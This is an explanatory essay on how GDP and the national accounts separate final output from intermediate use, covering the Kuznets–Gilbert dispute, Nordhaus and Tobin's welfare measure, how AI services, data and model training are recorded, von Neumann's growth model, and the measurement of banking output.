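# Measuring how much economic output serves human welfare

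## What GDP counts and what it leaves open

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a period, usually a quarter or a year, minus the inputs that producers buy from one another and use up. Statistical offices compile it under the System of National Accounts (SNA), which the United Nations describes as the internationally agreed standard for measuring economic activity. Countries follow the standard voluntarily, and the United Nations' *Report of the Intersecretariat Working Group on National Accounts* (2023) acknowledges that nobody can enforce it. The latest edition of the SNA, from 2025, keeps the basic theory of the 2008 edition, according to the United Nations.

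GDP was designed to measure production. Economists have argued since the first official estimates about whether it can also show how much of that production benefits people and how much consists of firms and machines supplying one another.

### Three routes to one total

To measure GDP, statisticians must first decide what counts as production. The production boundary includes nearly everything that people sell, the services that governments provide free or cheaply, and a few things that are never sold, such as the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. It excludes unpaid cooking, cleaning and childcare, so a family's housework adds to GDP only if the family pays someone to do it.

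Within the boundary, the main danger is counting the same thing more than once. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for $100, the miller sells flour to a baker for $160, and the baker sells bread to households for $250. Sales total $510, but that counts the wheat three times, as wheat, in the flour and in the bread. Statisticians avoid this by counting each producer's value added, which is its sales minus the goods and services it bought from others and used up. If the farmer buys nothing, the farmer adds $100, the miller $60 and the baker $90, for a total of $250. GDP by the production route is the sum of all producers' value added, plus taxes on products and minus subsidies on them.

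The income approach gives the same figure, because all value added becomes someone's income. If the three businesses pay $165 in wages, the remaining $85 is profit. The expenditure approach counts only the final purchase, the $250 that households spent on bread. The three totals must in principle be equal, but statisticians build them from different records, and the gaps between them help to expose mistakes.

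The expenditure route has a well-known formula:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

- C is household consumption, such as food, rent, haircuts and phone contracts.
- I is investment, meaning spending on assets that producers use for more than a year (machines, buildings, software, research), together with new housing and changes in inventories.
- G is government consumption, such as schooling, courts and defence. Most of it has no market price, so statisticians value it at what it costs to provide. Pensions and benefits stay out of G and turn up in C when the recipients spend them. (The SNA puts government investment in I; the main American tables put it in G.)
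- X is exports and M is imports. Imports come off because C, I and G already include them. An imported phone that costs $800 adds $800 to C and $800 to M, and leaves GDP where it was.

Final demand consists of consumption (C), investment (I), government spending (G) and exports (X). Producers' other purchases are intermediate use, which GDP excludes. The statistics underlying GDP include "use tables", which divide each product's uses between these two categories (van de Ven, 2022).

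Whether a purchase counts as an intermediate input, consumption or investment depends on who buys it and how long it lasts. Flour is an intermediate input when a baker buys it and consumption when a household does. If the baker also buys a $50 oven from a local workshop that made it without bought-in parts, the oven counts as investment because it will last for years, and GDP rises from $250 to $300 although nobody has eaten any more bread. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) point out in *Making AI Count* that, likewise, AI services are intermediate inputs when firms use them in their work, while a household's subscription to the same services is consumption.

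Statisticians can compile GDP without asking whether purchases leave buyers better off. For example, consumption (C) includes spending on both cigarettes and the nicotine patches people use to quit smoking.

### Kuznets against the Commerce Department

The United States had no official figure for the size of its economy when the Great Depression began. In 1932, Senator Robert La Follette secured a resolution ordering one, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020). Simon Kuznets, an economist at the National Bureau of Economic Research, led the work that produced the U.S. Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934). It showed that national income had fallen by more than half in three years.

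Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP* collects passages in which Kuznets complained that users of national income figures read their own ideas of welfare into them. He wrote that a nation with twice another's income is twice "as well off" only under a long list of conditions.

Kuznets nevertheless wanted the total to reflect welfare more closely. In 1937 he called for estimates that would leave out armaments, most advertising, much of finance and speculation, and the costs that city life imposes on people who have to earn a living there, such as subway fares. A commuter pays the fare to get to work, so it looks more like a business expense than a pleasure.

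Kuznets (1946), in *Problems of Interpretation*, explained this by asking what the economy is for. Cream that a dairy turns into butter is clearly an intermediate product. But the butter is used up too, when a worker eats it and is fit for work the next day, so physical disappearance can't determine which products are final. If the economy's only purpose is to grow, everything people eat is an input, and national income is just the net increase in the population, its efficiency and the stock of goods. If its purpose is to satisfy people's wants, household consumption is final and counts in full. Kuznets took the second view, on the principle that "national income is for man", and conceded that the reasoning that treats a bus fare as an input has to stop somewhere. Someone who treats education as job training and a home as a way to keep a worker fit for work will have no final consumption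 left.

The Commerce Department took the opposite approach during the Second World War, for largely practical reasons. *Measures and Motivations* (Kane, 2012) describes how analysts tried to work out how much output would be left for civilians in 1943, when the White House planned to spend $56 billion on defence. They subtracted defence spending from national income as Kuznets had defined it. This left $81 billion for 1941 ($94 billion minus $13 billion) and a projected $54 billion for 1943 ($110 billion minus $56 billion), so civilians would apparently have to give up a third of their goods.

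Milton Gilbert, who ran the department's estimates, thought this was the wrong subtraction. National income left out business taxes, which the government could spend on the war, and depreciation (the value that capital loses through wear and obsolescence), which firms could leave unreplaced for a while. Gilbert's team published a larger total that included both, called gross national product (GNP). GNP, the predecessor of GDP, covers what a country's residents earn anywhere, while GDP covers what anyone produces on its territory. The new figures, broken down by type of spending, were much less frightening. About 10 percent of the war output would have to come out of services, everyday goods and civilian government, and 48 percent out of private investment and durable goods such as cars. More workers, longer hours and higher productivity would supply the rest.

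Gilbert used the type of purchaser to decide what counted as final in GNP. Everything that individuals and governments bought was final, but business purchases were final only if they were structures or equipment. Tanks, police patrols and school lessons therefore all counted at full cost.

Kuznets objected that much government activity serves business, so its value is already included in the price of what business sells. He also objected that under this rule public spending raises measured output by definition, whether or not it benefits anyone. Gilbert and three colleagues replied in 1948 that sorting purchases by function was unworkable. One of them, George Jaszi, had argued that nobody could separate the government services that help firms from those that help people. A series that removed "regrettable necessities" decade after decade would also require statisticians to make bold assertions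 about how social and political conditions had changed.

Gilbert had the better case on practicality, and the purchaser rule survived. He later led the development of accounts for western Europe, work that fed into the first SNA in 1953. But the rule's practicality does not justify treating the result as a measure of welfare. If the world becomes more dangerous and spending on weapons rises, a statistician who follows the rule correctly will record that world as richer.

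### Nordhaus and Tobin do the sum

A generation later, the Yale economists Nordhaus and Tobin (1972) tried what Gilbert had called impractical. In *Is Growth Obsolete?*, they built a "measure of economic welfare" (MEW), largely by rearranging the national accounts. They moved commuting, police, sanitation, road maintenance and defence out of final output, treating these as things people buy only so that they can enjoy something else. Jorgenson (2018), in *Production and Welfare*, describes the MEW as an answer to Kuznets's challenge.

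Defence was their clearest case. American defence spending rose from about $0.5 billion in 1929 to $50 billion in 1965, and they did not believe that the country had become a hundred times more secure. They accepted that the spending might still be sensible, since people facing a threat may well be better off armed, but they argued that a measure of welfare should count the threat as a loss.

They then added estimates for things that GNP omits, above all leisure and unpaid work, and subtracted the investment needed to sustain consumption as the economy grew.

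| Billions of dollars, 1958 prices | 1929 | 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross national product | 203.6 | 617.8 |
| Depreciation | −20.0 | −54.7 |
| Government spending reclassified as instrumental | −6.7 | −63.2 |
| Private spending reclassified as instrumental | −10.3 | −30.9 |
| Leisure | +339.5 | +626.9 |
| Unpaid work | +85.7 | +295.4 |
| Drawbacks of city life | −12.5 | −34.6 |
| Services of public and private capital | +29.7 | +78.9 |
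| Further depreciation | −19.3 | −92.7 |
| Investment needed to keep pace with growth | −46.1 | −101.8 |
| Sustainable MEW | 543.6 | 1,241.1 |

"Is Growth Obsolete?" estimates that "regrettable" items doubled from 8 to 16 percent of GNP, though its table puts the second figure nearer 15. Its main result is that welfare per head grew by 1.1 percent a year between 1929 and 1965, compared with 1.7 percent for net national product (GNP minus depreciation).

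That result is less certain than its decimal places suggest. Removing only the regrettable items lowers the growth of total net product from about 3.2 to 2.9 percent a year. Most of the slowdown comes from leisure, a very large item that grew slowly. Its measured growth depends on an assumption about whether technology has made an hour of free time more valuable. Nordhaus and Tobin tried three versions. Over the 36 years, sustainable welfare per head rose by 19 percent in the most pessimistic, 43 percent in the one they preferred and 126 percent in the most optimistic, while net national product per head rose by 88 percent. No data could settle the assumption at the time, so welfare could have grown much more slowly than output or considerably faster.

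The end of World War II gives firmer evidence that output and welfare can move in opposite directions. Between 1945 and 1947, GNP fell by 13 percent as military spending collapsed, while the consumption that Nordhaus and Tobin counted as welfare rose by more than 4 percent.

The standard has since moved slightly towards Kuznets. For the 2025 edition, the United Nations working group recommended growth in net domestic product (GDP minus depreciation and the depletion of natural resources) as the "conceptually preferred" measure of economic growth, to be used alongside GDP growth. The new edition also has three chapters on well-being and sustainability. A policy brief from the International Panel on Social Progress, IPSP (2026), proposes pairing GDP in everyday use with the SNA's measure of household disposable income, adjusted to include state-provided services such as health care. None of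 this changes the purchaser rule. Hulten and Nakamura (2022), in *Is GDP Becoming Obsolete?*, call GDP indispensable for policy but unpersuasive as a guide to individual well-being.

### Why AI revives the question

Throughout these arguments, production needed workers, and workers and their families bought most of what the economy produced. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could remove this safeguard. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70 percent of GDP and payment for labour around 60 percent. The two are connected, since people can buy things mainly because they can do useful work. If AI does that work instead, money stops flowing mainly to workers, households lose purchasing power, and firms have less reason to make what people want. GDP could still grow through spending on data centres and whatever AI systems and their operators buy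 from each other. That would be close to the economy Kuznets described and rejected, in which human consumption is one input among others. The argument is weakest at the step from lost wages to lost purchasing power. As the paper acknowledges, people who own capital or receive public transfers can keep consuming without a wage, so much depends on who owns the machines and what governments do.

It is easy to slide between three claims here: that the human share of output falls, that human welfare stagnates, and that human welfare falls. Take an economy with a GDP of 100, of which households consume 70, and let GDP double while prices and population stay the same. If households now consume 100, their share has dropped from 70 to 50 percent, yet they have 43 percent more than before. If they still consume 70, they have gained nothing from the doubling. If they consume 60, they are worse off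 in a country that is twice as rich on paper. (Consumption stands in for welfare here only to keep the arithmetic short.)

Kulveit and colleagues draw a similar distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, and may grow richer, while their influence over the economy shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. A falling share is enough to establish relative disempowerment, but it is little evidence of whether people can meet their basic needs. "Decoupling" fits only where output grows while the welfare of most people stagnates or falls.

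The claims also need different evidence. Anyone can calculate household consumption as a share of GDP from the national accounts, but a fall in that share may mean only that a country is investing heavily now in order to consume more later. The share can also mislead by staying high when households spend more each year on things they wouldn't choose for their own sake, such as commuting and locks.

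## How production by machines for machines enters the accounts

A power company can sell electricity to a data centre, which sells computing to an AI company, which sells its services to another business, without a household buying anything. How much of this counts towards GDP depends on what the last business does with its purchase. The purchaser rule lets national accountants separate household consumption from everything else, but the standard tables don't show whether people or machines produced the output.

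### The grocer's AI bill

Suppose a power firm sells $20 of electricity to a data centre. The data centre sells $60 of computing to an AI firm, the AI firm sells $100 of services to a grocer, and the grocer sells $150 of food to households. None of them buys anything else. Sales add up to $330, which statisticians call gross output. GDP, the sum of the four firms' value added, is $150.

AI companies can't raise GDP merely by trading with one another, however large their revenues become. If two AI firms sell the same $100 of services back and forth ten times before the grocer gets them, gross output rises by $1,000, but GDP doesn't change because each resale adds $100 to one firm's sales and $100 to the other's purchases. If the AI firms add a markup while households still pay $150 for food, the markup comes out of the grocer's value added.

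Gross output is also a poor measure of how much the machines are used. If the power firm, the data centre and the AI firm merged, two of the sales would disappear and gross output would fall from $330 to $250, though the same computers would be running and GDP would still be $150.

In a variation on the original example, the AI firm spends the year training a new model for its own future use, and the grocer sells the same $150 of food without any AI. The model will be useful for more than a year, so statisticians record the training as $100 of investment in research.

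| Dollars | Output | Value added if the grocer buys AI services | Value added if the AI firm trains a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power firm | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Data centre | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| AI firm | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Grocer | 150 | 50 | 150 |
| Total | 330 | 150 | 250 |

GDP is now $250 ($150 of consumption and $100 of investment), but households still get $150 of food. Machine output cancels out of GDP when another producer uses it up, but counts in full when statisticians capitalise it, meaning they record it as an asset rather than a running cost.

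The extra $100 is real here. The grocer does for itself what it used to pay the AI firm to do, and the economy ends the year with a new model that may make food cheaper later. But the same $100 can appear even if nobody does anything differently. *Digitalisation*, the United Nations' draft of the 2025 SNA chapter on digital products, treats a software licence that runs for more than a year as an asset of the user and a shorter one as an input. (One-year licences that renew automatically also count as assets, for practical reasons.) If the grocer swaps its monthly contract for a two-year licence costing $100, GDP in the first year is $250 instead of $150. Net domestic product deducts the extra $100 over the two years.

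*Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) works through similar cases for the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). When a telecommunications company pays $100 for a customer-service application with AI in it, GDP rises by $100, as investment in software. If the company develops the application in-house, GDP also rises by $100, half of it research and half software. In another example, a software designer pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the resulting program for $100. The $25 is an input, so GDP rises by $100, not $125. All of that $100 is investment, and no household has bought anything. Any productivity gain from the code generator should appear in the designer's profits, where BEA can't separate it from other profit.

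### From data centres to final buyers

In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) use hypothetical purchases to trace where computing from American data centres goes. Final buyers purchase some of it directly. The rest becomes an input for companies that sell AI services or make something else. Final buyers also purchase some of the AI services, and other industries use the rest to make products that eventually reach final buyers.

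| Purchase | Entry in the American accounts | Adds directly to GDP? |
|---|---|---|
| A consumer buys a ChatGPT subscription | Household consumption | Yes |
| OpenAI trains a model on Amazon's cloud | Investment in research | Yes |
| The Defense Department runs its models on Microsoft's cloud | Government consumption | Yes |
| A foreign firm uses Google's cloud in an American data centre | Exports | Yes |
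| A car maker runs its production line from an AI data centre | Intermediate use | No |
| A company buys ChatGPT for its staff | Intermediate use | No |

A household makes only one of the four purchases that count directly. The car maker's purchase may still benefit households through cheaper or better cars, and GDP includes the cost of the computing when somebody buys the car.

A country's GDP counts exports as final output even when the foreign buyer is a business that uses them in production. If the grocer in the earlier example is in Canada and the other businesses are in the United States, American GDP includes the full $100 of AI services as exports. Canada records $150 of consumption minus $100 of imports, or $50. The two countries' GDP still adds up to $150, but the American figures on their own show $100 of final output that went to a business.

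Nobody seems to know how much computing goes to final use and how much to intermediate use. Carpinelli and her co-authors found no data on the split. They assumed that a large share goes to final users, because businesses outside the AI industry had only begun to adopt AI. Their outlook for GDP depends on this assumption. They estimate that a fully used AI data centre earns back its cost in about a year, so sales from new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as the spending on building them, but only if those sales are to final users.

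The assumption looks doubtful. The United Nations draft describes cloud computing as mainly an input into other production, and the argument from low adoption gets weaker as more businesses take up AI. The sums are large, with the three largest public clouds taking in around $350 billion over four quarters, though that includes ordinary computing as well as AI. Even if most computing did go to final users, those users would include AI companies training their next models, so households would not necessarily be getting most of it.

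### Data and AI as assets

The boundary between inputs and assets has moved before. BEA began counting software as an asset in 1998 and research in 2013 (Santiago Calderón 2026, *Toward Economics Statistics On*). The 2025 SNA moves it again to include data that organisations compile for their own use, which the old rules treated differently from data compiled for sale. To qualify as an asset, data must be digital and useful in production for more than a year. Payroll records that a company keeps only to pay its staff don't qualify, but they can if the company deliberately stores them to redesign its pay scales.

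The standard mostly changes how AI is labelled. It treats AI systems as a special type of software and encourages countries to report them on a separate line. Software already counts as investment, so the new line makes AI easier to find but adds nothing to GDP. The drafters also considered AI systems that improve through use. They decided not to record this learning as investment because it probably costs little, but statisticians may assume that such systems last longer.

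Capitalising data, on the other hand, does raise GDP. Take a firm that sells $100 of goods, buys no inputs, pays its workers $60 and keeps $40. During the year, its staff also put together a customer database worth $20. Under the old rules the firm's value added is $100. Under the new ones it has produced a $20 asset as well, so value added is $120 and profit goes from $40 to $60. The workers get the same pay and the customers get the same goods. (Government data adds less. Statisticians already value government output at cost, so the only new item is the depreciation of the data.)

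Companies rarely sell this kind of data, so BEA estimates its value from the cost of the work:

Investment in data = k × Σ (τ × W × E)

For each occupation, E is the number of employees, W their average pay and τ the share of their time spent producing data. The factor k scales labour costs up to include other costs, such as equipment and bought-in services. Santiago Calderón used job descriptions and online job advertisements to set τ at 90 percent for data entry keyers, 60 percent for database administrators and 30 percent for accountants. An accountant who earns $80,000 therefore contributes $24,000 of labour to data, which would count as $48,000 of investment if k were 2.

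On this method, American investment in data grew from $205 billion in 1997 to $875 billion in 2024, about 3 percent of GDP. Capitalising it raises average GDP growth between 2002 and 2024 from 2.14 to 2.21 percent a year, adding roughly 1.5 percent to GDP over the period. Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner found in *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S* that it also makes the contribution of information technology capital to GDP growth about a third larger. Measured productivity growth becomes slightly slower, according to BEA's *Reclassifying Own-Account Data as a Capital Asset*, because some of what had looked like greater efficiency was a growing stock of data.

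These figures are experimental. The United Nations wants countries to adopt the new treatment in 2029 or 2030, and until BEA does, published American GDP will leave this data out. Net domestic product would change much less than GDP because data loses its value quickly. Depreciation of data came to 2.54 percent of GDP in 2024, nearly as much as investment in data.

There is a good case for the change as a way to measure production, since a database that helps a firm for five years is a lasting input, much like an oven. The change also enlarges the part of GDP that households never buy.

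BEA's formula starts from people's pay, a weakness that matters more as AI improves. If AI systems take over the work of the clerks and accountants who compile a company's data, estimated investment could fall while the amount of data grows. The factor k would make up for this only slowly, if at all, because BEA takes it from two computing industries and averages it over ten years. So the accounts could omit some of the data that machines produce for other machines, even after the new rules make that data an asset.

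### Why AI inputs are hard to see

AI services that businesses buy as a running cost are much harder to identify in the accounts. Use tables record which industries buy which products, but Coyle and Poquiz point out that the product categories are too coarse to separate AI from other purchases. Highfill and colleagues observe that the American tables distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking but have no category solely for AI.

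In two British surveys, for 2023 and 2024, about a fifth of firms said they were using or testing AI, but neither survey covered how much they spent, which statisticians need for the tables. Much AI also comes inside other products, such as Microsoft Office and Adobe Acrobat, so there is no separate payment to record. Statisticians can treat the new functions as an improvement in quality and adjust the price index for software, but this won't show which industries use the AI.

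AI services received little attention in the drafting of the new standard. The United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* records one comment that the draft chapter's section on AI neither mentioned nor explained AI services. The proposed remedy was to add five words to the paragraph on cloud computing.

More detailed tables would help, but Coyle and Poquiz doubt that they would reveal how AI changes the way businesses work. They compare AI with the steam engine. If input-output tables had existed during the industrial revolution, they would have shown the cotton industry using more engines and producing more cotton, but not the rise of the factory system. Historians would also have needed to count new factories and urban textile workers. Similarly, today's tables may show a drug company still buying legal advice from the same law firm after AI has taken over most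 of the drafting.

Suppose the grocer once did all its work with its own staff, had value added of $150 and paid most of that in wages. It then replaces many of its staff with $100 of AI services. Households still buy $150 of food and GDP is still $150, but $100 of income has moved from the grocer to the AI firm, the data centre and the power company. This shift would not change the GDP total, but it would appear in the grocer's wage bill and spending on inputs if the tables were detailed enough.

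Coyle and Poquiz recommend that statistical offices start with transaction records of what firms pay for AI, and ask the large AI providers what customers use it for.

### Von Neumann's limiting case

In the extreme case of production for its own sake, people consume only what keeps them working, and everything else goes back into production. The mathematician John von Neumann (1945), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, worked out how such an economy would grow. In his model, which he first presented in 1932, goods produce other goods, and workers' necessities are inputs, much like fuel. All income beyond those necessities goes into expansion, and labour and natural resources never run short. Kurz and Salvadori (2004), in *Von Neumann, the Classical Economists and Arrow–Debreu*, show how close this is to the view of the classical economists, who treated necessary wages as an input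 as indispensable as raw materials or tools.

Each production process *i* turns a quantity a<sub>ij</sub> of every good *j* into a quantity b<sub>ij</sub> one period later. The unknowns are how intensively the economy runs each process (x<sub>i</sub>), the price of each good (y<sub>j</sub>), the factor α by which the economy grows each period, and the interest factor β. Two conditions tie them together:

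- α Σ<sub>i</sub> a<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>i</sub> ≤ Σ<sub>i</sub> b<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>i</sub> for every good. The economy can't put more of a good into the next round than it made in this one.
- β Σ<sub>j</sub> a<sub>ij</sub>y<sub>j</sub> ≥ Σ<sub>j</sub> b<sub>ij</sub>y<sub>j</sub> for every process. No process earns more than the rate of interest, and nobody runs a process that earns less.

Von Neumann proved that a solution always exists and that α equals β, so the economy grows at the rate of interest.

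A version with a single all-purpose good shows how national accountants would record this. Suppose 100 units go in, of which production uses up 70 and the workers eat 30, and 110 units come out. All 110 go into the next period, which employs 10 percent more workers on the same ration. Under SNA rules, GDP is 110 − 70 = 40, of which 30 is household consumption and 10 is investment. GDP grows by 10 percent each period and doubles in under eight periods, but consumption per worker never rises. Household consumption stays at 75 percent of GDP, a higher share than in the United States. Von Neumann counts the workers' food as an input, so his surplus is only 10.

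Suppose an automated process becomes available that turns 100 units into 120, with production using up 99 and the few remaining workers eating 1. The interest factor rises to 1.20. Businesses abandon the old process because it returns only 110 units, less than the 120 needed at that rate. GDP is only 21 at first, but after eight periods it is about 90, compared with about 86 under the old process. Consumption is then about 4 units instead of 64. This case would be obvious in the accounts, because households would be consuming less than 5 percent of GDP.

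To isolate how goods produce one another, von Neumann assumed that all surplus is reinvested, and the bleak result depends on that assumption. According to the HET Website, a reference site on the history of economic thought, the economist Michio Morishima extended the model in 1960 to let workers choose what to buy and capitalists spend part of their profits. If the owners in the 110-unit economy consume half of the surplus, total consumption rises from 30 to 35 in the first period, and growth falls from 10 to 5 percent.

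## The financial sector as an earlier case of disputed value added

National accountants had trouble measuring the output of banks long before that of AI companies. Banks charge openly for some services, such as arranging mergers or changing currency, but much of their income comes from lending at higher interest rates than they pay depositors. This part of their work has no visible price, and economists disagree about how much of it benefits anyone. The disagreement became more important as the industry grew. *The Contribution of the Financial Sector* (Haldane, Brennan and Madouros, 2010) puts American finance at about 2 percent of GDP in the 1950s and about 8 percent at the time of writing. In Britain, financial intermediaries earned about 1.5 percent of all profits between 1948 and 1978, and about 15 percent in 2008.

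### From transfer to output

Suppose a bank lends $100 at 7 percent and holds $80 of deposits, on which it pays 1 percent. Over a year it collects $7 in interest and pays $0.80. It also earns $1 in fees and buys $2 of electricity, software and other inputs. If statisticians count only the fees as output, the bank's value added is minus $1, even though the bank may be very profitable.

Assa (2015), in *Financial Output as Economic Input*, describes three ways of handling this. According to Assa, the 1953 SNA treated interest as a transfer of money, like a social security payment, so banks' margins didn't count as output. However, that edition also described a way to impute a charge to depositors. The 1968 edition did count the margins, but it assigned them all as a cost to an imaginary industry that produced nothing, whose negative value added cancelled the banks' gain and left GDP unchanged.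 Under the 1968 method, British finance had value added of £39.8 billion in 2003. Without the £45.9 billion that statisticians imputed from interest margins, the figure would have been minus £6.1 billion.

The 1993 edition assigned the margins to the banks' actual customers, a change that van de Ven, lead editor of the 2025 SNA, lists under the "financialization of the economy". It called them "financial intermediation services indirectly measured", or FISIM:

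FISIM = (loan rate − reference rate) × loans + (reference rate − deposit rate) × deposits

The reference rate should represent the pure cost of borrowing, with no payment for services and as little as possible for risk. British statisticians have used Bank Rate, the central bank's policy rate. With a reference rate of 3 percent, the bank in the example produces 4% × $100 + 2% × $80 = $5.60 of services. That is $0.60 less than its interest margin of $6.20. The difference is the 3 percent return on the $20 that the bank lends from its own funds, and this return is not a charge to any customer.

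Whether FISIM adds to GDP depends on who the customers are. If the borrowers are bakeries and the depositors are households, the $4 on loans is an input to baking and is subtracted from the bakeries' value added. The $1.60 on deposits is household consumption and adds to GDP. In 2008, other firms used about 40 percent of British financial services, households 32 percent and foreigners 28 percent, according to Burgess (2011), in *Measuring financial sector output and its contribution to UK GDP*. The firms' share includes services to people with mortgages, because national accountants treat homeowners as businesses that produce housing for themselves.

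Not every country adopted the new method at once. The 1993 edition let statisticians keep the imaginary industry if they lacked the data to identify users, and Britain initially did so.

### Counting risk as output

If the bank's borrowers become more likely to default and the bank raises its loan rate to 9 percent to cover the expected losses, FISIM rises to 6% × $100 + 2% × $80 = $7.60. The bank does nothing more for its customers, but its measured output is 36 percent higher.

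Shares in the major global banks lost about half their value in the last quarter of 2008, after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Haldane and colleagues point out that in the same quarter the value added of British finance, before adjusting for inflation, grew at the fastest rate on record and reached 9 percent of the economy. The industry's gross profits rose by £5 billion, also a record, to reach £20 billion. Haldane and colleagues argue that this was partly because banks were charging more to cover expected losses, and statisticians recorded the extra charge as output.

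The inflation-adjusted output of British finance also grew by 5 percent in 2008, while GDP slipped by 0.1 percent. Wider margins can't explain this growth, because British statisticians hold margins at their base-year level when they calculate real FISIM. Real FISIM therefore changes mainly with the inflation-adjusted stock of loans and deposits. But if house prices double and banks lend twice as much on the same houses, this method makes them appear to provide twice the service. Burgess found that the number of mortgages lenders approved was fairly stable between 2002 and 2007, while the stock of mortgage debt rose by almost 60 percent after adjusting for general inflation. Counting services directly can give a higher figure, however. In most countries, bank services to depositors grew faster between 2000 and 2008 when economists counted transactions than when they used the stock of deposits.

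Basu, Inklaar and Wang (2008), in *The Value of Risk*, removed compensation for risk from the American figures for bank output. They replaced the nearly risk-free reference rate with the return on market securities about as risky as each type of loan: mortgage-backed securities for home loans, securities backed by car and credit card debt for consumer loans, and commercial paper (short-term company debt) for business loans. Whatever a borrower pays above that return is the bank's charge for screening and monitoring. The rest of the interest is a return to the people who put up the money and bear the risk, which statisticians already exclude from a lender's output when the lender is a bondholder.

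In the example, suppose bonds as risky as the bank's loans yield 5 percent at first and 7 percent after the borrowers become riskier.

| Measured output, dollars | Loan rate 7% | Loan rate 9% |
|---|---|---|
| FISIM with a 3% reference rate | 5.60 | 7.60 |
| The same, with margins held at their base-year level | 5.60 | 5.60 |
| Reference rate for loans matched to their risk | 3.60 | 3.60 |

Basu and colleagues estimate that between 1997 and 2007 the official method overstated banks' imputed output by 45 percent on average, total bank output by 21 percent and GDP by 0.3 percent. The effect on GDP is small partly because lowering the estimate of banks' services to businesses raises the estimate of those businesses' own value added. The correction also reduces the share of the banking industry's value added that went to capital from 59 percent, which was higher than in oil refining, to 42 percent,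 the same as in the private sector as a whole.

The correction works only if the chosen securities are as risky as the loans. Haldane and colleagues imagine a bank that lends £100 at 7 percent when the risk-free rate is 5 percent. FISIM is £2. If the borrower is a sound company whose bonds would pay 6 percent, the corrected figure is £1. But if the bank mistakes a weak company, whose bonds would pay 7 percent, for a sound one, it has added nothing, and a statistician who accepts its judgement still records £1. Before the crisis, some banks became worse at screening and monitoring borrowers, and statisticians had no way to show this at the time.

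### Assa's proposal to subtract finance

Jacob Assa, an economist who has worked at the United Nations, would go much further and treat the whole financial industry as a cost. He argues that finance only moves money around, and that money is useless until someone spends it on something else. In his view, statisticians already treat banks' interest margins as an input to other industries, so they should subtract fees as well.

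His "Final GDP" first leaves out the value added of finance, insurance and real estate, and then subtracts the same amount again as a cost to everyone else. An article of his that Artepolitica republished gives the results for the United States:

| GDP per head, 2011 international dollars | 1990 | 2011 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official GDP | 37,062 | 49,782 | +34% |
| Without finance, insurance and real estate | 27,224 | 31,841 | +17% |
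| Final GDP | 17,387 | 13,901 | −20% |

The fall of 20 percent comes from the second subtraction, which is hard to justify. If a bakery sells $100 of bread to households and pays a bank $10 in fees, the bank's value added is $10, the bakery's is $90 and GDP is $100. Statisticians have already subtracted the fee as a cost in calculating the bakery's value added. Leaving out the bank reduces GDP to $90, and Assa's method subtracts another $10, which reduces it to $80, although households still have $100 of bread. If households pay the $10 fee themselves, GDP is $110, and someone who regards banking as a necessary cost can reasonably subtract $10. Nordhaus and Tobin treated commuting this way and subtracted it only once.

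Assa's figures also cover far more than banking. He puts finance, insurance and real estate at 36 percent of American GDP in 2011, while financial intermediaries accounted for about 8 percent in 2010, according to a VoxEU article by Haldane and Madouros. Real estate includes the rent people pay for their homes, which are clearly useful.

The main evidence for Final GDP is that it follows employment and median income more closely than GDP does. But any measure that drops a fast-growing industry with few workers is likely to follow employment better. Assa's *Put Out the Fire in GDP* gives the example of a firm that manages $1 billion with 100 staff and would not need 900 more if its assets grew tenfold. The same could be true of an AI company whose sales grow much faster than its workforce. Leaving that company out of GDP would make GDP follow employment more closely, whether or not its customers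 benefited.

Assa (2018), in *Finance, social value, and the rhetoric of GDP*, considers all measures like GDP, including his own, a form of "numerical rhetoric", because each depends on a view about which activities are productive. He therefore does not claim that his measure is more objective than GDP. He is right that the treatment of finance involved a choice, and banks had a say in later ones. Assa and Kvangraven, in *Imputing Away the Ladder*, report that central banks and regional banks sent nearly half of the 74 comments in the consultation on the 2008 SNA.

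### Services that people do use

One argument for counting finance is that customers would miss its services. Banks keep money safe, process payments, turn savings into loans and help people insure themselves. Burgess argues that leaving out the services without an explicit charge would clearly understate what banks do. Zuluaga, of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British think tank, says that because the value finance creates is intangible, its contribution is overlooked by critics such as the former regulator Lord Turner, who called large parts of the sector "socially useless".

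Deposits give some evidence that people value bank services. Burgess considers a customer who keeps £500 in a high-street account at 3 percent when Bank Rate is 5 percent, and so gives up £10 a year. With an internet account paying 4.5 percent, the customer would give up only £2.50. The £7.50 difference is a rough measure of what the customer will pay to be able to walk into a branch, though it tends to be too high because some people stay with a bank only to avoid the nuisance of moving.

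Risk is a harder case. Haldane and Madouros accept that managing risk is productive, because banks employ people to check borrowers and monitor loans, but they don't accept that bearing risk is productive. A household that buys a company's bonds also bears risk, and nobody counts that as production. Sharing risk can still make people better off, but on this view the pay for bearing it is a return on capital rather than the price of a service.

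Banks didn't bear all of this risk either. By one estimate, governments' implicit support for about 25 of the largest global banks was worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year between 2007 and 2010, compared with average annual profits of about $170 billion at the largest banks before the crisis. Since that support lowered banks' borrowing costs, some of their measured value added was probably a transfer from taxpayers.

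All this makes more difference to the apparent size of finance than to GDP. Burgess estimates that if real FISIM had grown half as fast as the official figures showed, British GDP growth between 1997 and 2007 would have been about 0.1 percentage points a year lower. He regards this as a very rough upper limit on the error.

### The 2025 standard and AI

The 2025 SNA keeps the imputation but renames it "implicit financial services on loans and deposits". In comments on a draft, the UK Statistics Authority (2025) objected to wording that implied customers owe the charge, since it is an imputation and not a legal obligation. In the first example, depositors receive $0.80 from the bank, but national accountants record them as receiving $2.40 of interest and spending $1.60 of it on bank services.

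According to Singh (2025), statisticians no longer count financial intermediation as part of central banks' output. They now value all of a central bank's output at cost, as a service to society as a whole, so its interest margins no longer affect its measured output.

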